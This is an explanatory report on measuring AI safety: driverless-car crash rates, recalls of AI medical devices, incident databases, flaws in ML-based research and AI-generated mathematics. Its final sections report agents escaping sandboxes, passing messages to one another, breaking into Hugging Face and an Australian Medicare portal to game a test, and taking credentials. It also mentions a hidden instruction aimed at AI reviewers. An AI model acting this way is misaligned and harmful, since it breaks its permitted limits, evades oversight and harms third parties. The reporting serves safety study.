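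A driverless car also has fewer people in it to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of all those with a driverless car, 44% of those where the driverless car had a passenger, and 66% of those with human drivers. Empty vehicles therefore explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash hurts someone. They can't explain why crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82%, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

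The average human driver may be too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of human-driven cars explains very little of the difference. Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

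### Who has checked the results

Most of this research comes from Waymo itself. Kusano, Scanlon and five colleagues (2023), who published an early comparison, all had Waymo email addresses. Peer-reviewed journals have since published the method, and Waymo releases its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re collaborated on the study of insurance claims.

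The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, events off public roads, and cases where a person was driving or no real crash had occurred, which left 736 incidents. They then read the description of each and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

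Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. One would expect this if better driving prevents the crashes a car causes more easily than those other drivers cause.

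IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, but different human benchmarks probably explain part of the gap. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its taxis operate and where people crash more.

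The IIHS study, still a preprint in July 2026, relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang found that these descriptions often omit relevant facts. In 46% of the crashes where another part of the form named a police agency, the description didn't mention police involvement and a language model classified the crash as too minor to report. But even if Teoh and colleagues missed as many reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the rate for human drivers.

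All this evidence is about one company. NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The study found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but nobody outside those companies can calculate crash rates from these counts. Jang instead compared the mix of crashes. Driverless cars had proportionally fewer single-vehicle crashes and fewer crashes while turning across another car's path, but that doesn't show how often they crash. Adding a line for mileage to a federal form could close this gap.

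A good average safety record doesn't rule out particular faults. CBT News reports that Waymo has had a string of recent recalls and that federal officials are examining specific incidents.

### What the miles show about deaths

American drivers cause about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, according to figures in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would cause about three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical comparison. Any fatal crash that met its criteria would be among the three crashes in its most severe category.

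Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's taxis have now driven almost that far. If none of their crashes had been fatal, the upper bound on their death rate, by the rule of three, would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. With one death, the bound would be about 1.75, too high to rule out that the taxis are deadlier than human drivers. The national average also includes motorways and rural roads, so it may not be the right benchmark for city streets.

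It would take about 550 million miles without a death to show that Waymo's taxis cause less than half as many deaths per mile as human drivers. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, the taxis would reach that distance in about 16 more months.

For now, serious injuries are the best guide to the risk of death. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes probably kills fewer people too, unless its remaining crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence because Waymo built both the software and the simulation.

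### Safer miles and more crashes

Waymo's data also make it possible to apply the test *H = r × U* to real figures. Under this test, safety keeps up with use only if total harm doesn't grow. In their first 71.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's taxis had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200.2 million miles they had about 46, or 0.23 per million. The rate fell by half, which is too much to be explained by chance, although the mix of cities also changed.

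Total harm still rose because the taxis drove many more miles each year. The public service began in 2020, and the fleet had driven only 56.7 million miles by the end of January 2025, according to *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It therefore took more than four years to reach 71.1 million miles, but less than a year and a half to drive the next 200.2 million. As a result, the taxis were having several times as many airbag crashes per year as before.

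By the strict test, safety at Waymo lagged behind use. But human drivers would have had over five times as many of these crashes over the same miles, and most of Waymo's passengers would presumably have travelled by car anyway, so this comparison shows no sign of a harmful lag.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical AI has no measure of use equivalent to mileage for cars. Researchers can count the devices the FDA has authorised and the recalls that followed, but a program that reads ten scans a week counts the same as one that reads ten thousand.

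*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 recalls, and delayed or lost function for 44. A recall doesn't always take a product off the market, since the manufacturer may only need to correct its software. The study didn't count injured patients.

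Lee and colleagues report that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices take this route, in which a manufacturer argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It doesn't require the manufacturer to test the device on patients beforehand. The early recalls could mean that some faults appear only when hospitals start using a product, or that manufacturers watch new products more closely.

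Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 3% of validated devices were recalled, for example, odds 2.8 times as high would mean a recall for about 8% of the others. The analysis adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company, but not for how many patients each device served, and a widely used product gives people more chances to find a fault. Wider use might also partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, and say the idea needs more research.

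A newer study, Ren, Fraser and Caiani's *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), found weaker evidence of the link with validation. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 (4.8%) were recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall (the risk at any given moment), but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, from a slight decrease to more than a tripling. The two studies cover mostly the same devices and period, so they don't independently confirm each other.

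Both studies also depend on what manufacturers made public. A company may have tested a device on patients without putting the results in the FDA's public summary, so the missing information could reflect a disclosure gap as well as an application gap, in which the manufacturer skipped a test it knew how to run. Ren, Fraser and Caiani also estimated a higher risk of recall for devices that people had used incorrectly, though again with wide uncertainty. If that link is real, tests of the software alone would miss some problems.

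These figures don't show whether AI devices are recalled more often than other devices, or whether recalls are rising faster than use. Many devices were also too new to have a full recall history. An estimated 8.2% of devices would have at least one recall within five years, compared with 3.4% within one year.

### How the incident databases collect cases

General databases cover everything from chatbots to face recognition, but their data is much weaker. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, asks people to submit cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors check each submission and decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. Stanford HAI considers these records higher in quality than automated ones, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and prominent events.

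The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search news in many languages. The monitor finds far more cases, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. It also includes "hazards", events that could lead to harm, and the software applies this category broadly. In April 2026 it listed the Indian government's decision to develop an autonomous rescue aircraft, and in December it listed a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. Neither event had hurt anyone. Between April and December, the monitor's total grew from about 14,200 entries to 19,500.

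Neither database can record harm that nobody reports. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026.

News coverage also affects which harms appear. A later roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) says that scams using fake videos remain prominent in its records because the press covers them prominently, and notes a new cluster of incidents involving agents. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts stories into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention while others lose it. A theme can therefore grow in the database because editors have become interested in it.

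### What a 55% rise can mean

The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If reporting stayed equally complete, the number of incidents per unit of use fell as long as use grew by more than 55%. For example, if use doubled, the rate fell by 22% (1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78).

Nobody has measured how much overall AI use grew over those twelve months. Waymo's driverless miles roughly tripled, from about 39 million in 2024 to 120 million in 2025. The number of chatbot users probably also grew by more than 55%, because the counts published in February and July 2026 differ by 43%. However, those counts may not cover the same products. So incidents per user may well have fallen while total harm increased.

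Completeness is the other unknown. The recorded number depends on the amount of use, the rate of harm and the share of harmful events that reach the database. In the following made-up scenarios for 2025, very different changes in the world all produce the same total:

| | Use | Harmful events | Events per unit of use | Share recorded | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 2.33% | 233 |
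| 2025, better reporting | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 3.62% | 362 |
| 2025, safer use | 200 | 15,540 | 78 | 2.33% | 362 |
| 2025, worse reporting | 200 | 20,000 | 100 | 1.81% | 362 |

When the database's incident count rises, we can't tell from it whether journalists or editors caught more of the same harm, or whether harm doubled and nearly half of the increase went unrecorded because editors couldn't keep up or the press lost interest. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for past years also change as editors add older events.

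Incident counts can fall because reporting rules change. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the level of damage at which companies must report a driverless-car crash, so fewer reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

The OECD partly corrects for growing media interest by dividing incidents by all news about AI, and says that incidents have fallen as a share of that news. But the amount of news is a poor measure of how much AI is used, because a surge of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share without preventing any harm.

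A single total of all AI incidents would be hard to interpret even with perfect reporting. TIME points out that the AI Incident Database groups vehicles, chatbots and other technologies together without a comprehensive structure, which makes trends hard to see. Each technology also needs its own measure of exposure, since the number of ordinary chatbot users, for example, is a poor guide to how many fake videos criminals make. The databases are more useful for discovering new kinds of harm, such as the recent agent incidents, than for judging whether AI is becoming safer.

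### Why chatbots and laboratories have no rate

A car crash happens at a known time and place, usually leaves visible damage and often brings the police. The law requires companies to report it, an odometer records the miles driven, and decades of data on human drivers provide a comparison. Waymo's safety record depends on all of these, and outsiders also needed the company to volunteer its mileage.

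Chatbot companies could count conversations much more easily than anyone can count the resulting harm. The harm may happen weeks later without the company ever learning of it, and the person might have made the same decision after an internet search. Nobody has a good estimate of how often people come to harm after asking a search engine or a friend the same question, so even a reliable rate for chatbots would have nothing to be compared with. New laws in the European Union and California require developers to report some incidents, but TIME notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones qualify. Bad medical advice from a chatbot would seldom meet that threshold.

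Accident rates should be easier to measure in self-driving laboratories, because their logs can show how many hours they operate and staff would notice a fire or a broken reactor. But these laboratories are not required to publish those records, and there is no comparable accident rate for laboratories where people do the same work.

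## Re-examination of published research that used machine learning

Accident and recall records rarely include harm that starts with a wrong research result. Suppose a study overstates how accurately a model predicts which of two cancer drugs will work better for a patient. Hospitals that trust the model will give some patients the worse drug, and nobody will report an accident, because those patients were already ill. An engineer who relies on a faulty simulation may also choose a part that is too weak, and a battery maker may base a product on a material that a laboratory misidentified.

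Wrong results are most dangerous when people act on them without further tests, and the danger shrinks as more checks come between the study and its users. A drug candidate picked by a faulty model still has to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials, so the mistake will usually waste money and time rather than kill people. A false theorem in pure mathematics endangers nobody directly.

### Data leakage

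Researchers measure a model's accuracy on test data that they kept out of its training. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, which makes the measured accuracy too high.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans, but 200 of them are copies of scans in the training data. The model has memorised those 200 and gets them all right, and it gets 560 of the other 800 right, or 70%. Its measured accuracy is 76%, but its accuracy on new scans is 70%. A hospital that used it for 1,000 new patients would expect 240 mistakes and get 300. Leakage can also make the worse of two models score higher. A simpler model that memorises nothing and scores 73% would rank below this one, although it would make fewer mistakes with new patients.

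Other kinds of leakage are harder to spot. Researchers may fill in missing values using averages from the whole data set before they separate the test data. A model may use an input that gives away the answer, as Epic's sepsis tool did with antibiotic prescriptions. The test data may also not represent the cases the study makes claims about, for example when a model meant to predict the future trains on events later than those in its test data.

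Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list grows whenever someone publishes another review, so the increase doesn't show that researchers were making more mistakes.

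The share of papers with errors varies widely between reviews. Reviewers found errors in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions, but in 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging. Two radiology reviews found them in 39 of 50 papers and 16 of 62. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate across science. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total of about 650 papers a likely "vast underestimate". Most of the fields on the list are medical, and they suspect this is because medical researchers check each other's work more.

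Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected some of the errors. They examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four, all of which had reported that complex models outperformed logistic regression, a simpler method. After the corrections, the complex models did not do substantively better in any of the four. The errors were in the data and code, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a failure of this kind shows that the evidence for a claim falls short, not that the claim is wrong.

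Errors in published research that used machine learning can go unnoticed for years. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, other researchers had cited a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* more than 600 times before anyone found the data leakage in it.

### Weak baselines

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if researchers compare it with the wrong thing. Engineers simulate the flow of air or water by solving equations on a grid of points. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answer faster.

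In a made-up example, a neural network takes 2 seconds and has an error of 2%. A conventional program takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, with an error of 0.1%, and 1 second on a coarse grid, with an error of 2%. At equal accuracy, the network is half as fast as the conventional program, although it looks 50 times faster when compared with the fine-grid run.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat a conventional method at solving fluid equations. In 60 of them (79%), the comparison used a weak baseline. Some of these made the mistake in the example, and others used a conventional method much slower than the best available.

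McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, which outperformed machine learning in seven. One paper had reported a 12-fold speed-up, but its method was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger conventional one. The most-cited paper had claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, and its network was still faster, but by a factor of 7. McGreivy and Hakim chose mostly well-known papers on fairly simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

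They also looked for missing negative results. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive ones and none reported only negative ones. They compared the 76 papers with 60 that used a type of neural network known to be slower than conventional methods at this task. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts mentioned speed or cost relative to conventional methods, compared with 8% in the second.

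That difference probably overstates the bias. McGreivy and Hakim required papers in the first group to compare speed, but did not require this of the second group. Only seven papers in the second group compared speed anywhere, and five of those did so in the abstract, a share close to the first group's. Only four of the 82 papers in the full review reported that machine learning did worse, which is a stronger sign of missing results. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but have not proved it.

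Inflated claims about speed create an indirect safety risk. A slow simulation only wastes computing time, but an engineer attracted by such a claim might adopt a neural network that becomes inaccurate in conditions unlike its training data, a weakness that conventional methods don't share.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in California, raised the question of whether its software had correctly identified the inorganic powders it made. The software used X-ray diffraction, the pattern in which a crystal scatters X-rays. The original abstract, still on the literature site QxMD, claimed 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days.

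Other scientists questioned both the identifications and the novelty. Diffraction patterns can be ambiguous, because compounds with similar arrangements of atoms scatter X-rays in similar ways. Szymanski and colleagues, who built the laboratory, replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, and removed the other four from the total because the results were inconclusive. They dropped one more compound from the discussion because it had been in the training data by mistake, a form of leakage. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of novel ones.

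If the dropped compound no longer counts as a target, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. That is still respectable for an automated laboratory, and reviewers checked the new analysis. The correction to the novelty claim matters more, because making a known compound shows that the robots work but isn't a discovery. The laboratory produced the results in 17 days, but the correction took more than two years.

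### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, some results can be checked much faster. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in the programming language Lean, in enough detail for a computer to test every step against the rules of logic. Quartz reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems, all with complete Lean proofs.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

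If each family has one main result, OpenAI's main results rose from 10 in August to 372 in October. The number with machine-checked proofs rose from 10 to about 156, and the number without them rose from zero to about 216. Checking grew very quickly but still fell behind output. If each of the 216 took a specialist two weeks to check, one person would need about eight years to check them all. OpenAI has promised more Lean proofs, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with such proofs at 42% in late November.

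The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

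Checking a proof can take less time than finding it. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

A Lean proof can be valid even when the written proof it is meant to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example using the theorem that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²*, which equals −1 at *x = 0*, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*, and produced a valid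 proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem but did not check the written argument.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function (measures of how it changes), while the closest Lean step needs five and so proves less. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

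Mathematicians can therefore use Lean to confirm that theorems are true as fast as AI proves them, as long as someone checks that each formal statement matches the original question. Those who want to understand the written argument or reuse its intermediate steps still have to check it themselves. No equivalent of Lean exists for checking whether a powder is the compound a laboratory intended to make, or whether a patient will respond to a drug.

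### Papers written by AI agents

Most research needs judgment about which experiments to run and what they show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

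They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had proposed ideas similar to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or hand-picked data, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Each left more than half of its model credit unspent. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had nearly all the same problems.

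Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the problems were basic enough that blind reviewers would probably have rejected the papers too. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents often abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

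The study also tested, in a limited way, whether AI can do the checking. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. However, one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers would recognise good work or reject everything.

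AI reviewers can also be manipulated. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to recommend it, written inside a figure in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher retracted the paper.

Human reviewers were overstretched before AI agents began writing papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer who submits many AI-written papers and announces only the accepted ones can therefore make a poor system look good. By contrast, the detailed reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study took experts days.

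Invented references are the best evidence that checking is getting worse over time. An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, published as a letter to *The Lancet* and reported by Retraction Watch, found that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent paper in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. The audit used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones, so the exact rates may be off. An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the journal looked it up, although the paper's results may still be right. Failing to look it up is an application gap, because anyone can check whether a paper exists.

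### Checklists, held-out tests and replication

Researchers can prevent most leakage simply by separating the test data before doing anything else, though some forms are still open research problems. In 2024, 19 researchers led by Kapoor and Narayanan published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 recommended practices, which Lyon (2024) describes in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*. Authors use it to justify their choices of data, tests and comparisons. They don't have to follow every item strictly, and under Princeton University's template, authors and referees decide which items are relevant. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many authors use the checklist or whether it prevents errors.

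Held-out tests are harder to get around, because outsiders keep the answers secret until the models have responded. McGreivy and Hakim recommend contests modelled on CASP, in which teams predict protein structures. First Proof, a 2026 challenge in mathematics, consisted of ten research problems that its authors had already solved. But OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that even there, correctness was hard to establish without experts. Such tests also need questions that someone has already answered, so they can measure how reliable a system is but can't confirm its new discoveries.

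Replication can confirm or overturn a result, as it did for the fluid equations. But it takes skilled work, and journals and employers tend to reward new findings more. McGreivy and Hakim therefore suggest registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. This would also make negative results less likely to go unpublished.

OpenAI has partly followed one set of recommendations for publishing mathematics produced by AI. An advisory group of mathematicians urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that in October OpenAI disclosed the computing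 power and the number of problems attempted, but not the prompts or the model's name. Sutherland also wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem are beyond its ability.

Prompt publication can conflict with careful checking. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. On 26 October the company announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. This time it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. The delay may spare other mathematicians a long and faulty paper, but until the proof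 is released they can't check the company's claim.

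## Five failures examined in detail

A detailed account of a single failure can sometimes show why nobody prevented it, which a count of accidents or faulty papers seldom does. Two of the five cases involve agents that OpenAI was testing, and the others involve a coding agent, driverless taxis and a consumer chatbot. The main questions are which safeguard was missing, whether anyone already knew how to provide it, and how long the failure took to come to light.

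### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website stores AI models and data sets that developers share. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another on an internal server and to reach the internet through it. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. An experimental model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of this.

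The agents were trying to score well on the test in a way its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Later reports gave a different explanation. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on every task, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. They had read online that the program also checked how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have raised their scores.

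OpenAI did not use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on the ExploitGym tests. This was the most important missing safeguard, and OpenAI already used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also ran the tests without the instructions and automatic checks it uses in its public products. In a later experiment, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

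OpenAI made both estimates after studying the attack, so they benefit from hindsight. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when many agents run at once. About 1,200 agents used the message board. If 300 of them would otherwise have attacked something, three still would, and one successful agent could tell the rest how it got in. The monitoring was therefore probably the more valuable of the two safeguards, if someone responded to the alarm.

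OpenAI's staff had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet, but the people who later handled the problem did not understand what this meant. On 5 July the security team investigated an outage the agents had caused. The team closed the known routes, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

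Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July, ten days after the break-in and about eight weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes address the application gap, but part of the problem is a research gap. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private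 data, but OpenAI has no training method that makes every agent behave this way. It is still developing ways to teach agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

The disclosure was unusually detailed, though outsiders could check only part of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

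OpenAI was less forthcoming about a similar incident earlier in the year, when a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. According to Fortune (2026), the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and the allegation remains unproven. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company conceded such incidents call for more transparency.

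### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. The agent ran on another experimental model without the full safeguards of a public product. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

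The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with statistics on Australia's public health insurance, and exploited a flaw to open non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Australian officials say the site holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

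Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. A minister released these documents in November at a senator's request.

| Event | Date (2026, Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
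| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |
| Prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. Its email arrived at 2.42 in the morning in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its long report on Hugging Face while Services Australia still knew nothing about the breach of its own portal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had even met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

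Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling people. He said it had learned that it is better to do so early, even with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The first notice was inaccurate despite the extra weeks. The September email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved credentials, according to a summary in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The difference matters because an agency that knows its credentials have leaked can replace them.

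The government's first account also proved too reassuring. Marles said the agents' visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", with access only to public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that a crime statistics site in New South Wales had returned internal settings and logs. OpenAI found no access to individual records at either. It remains unclear whether the Victorian information should have been public.

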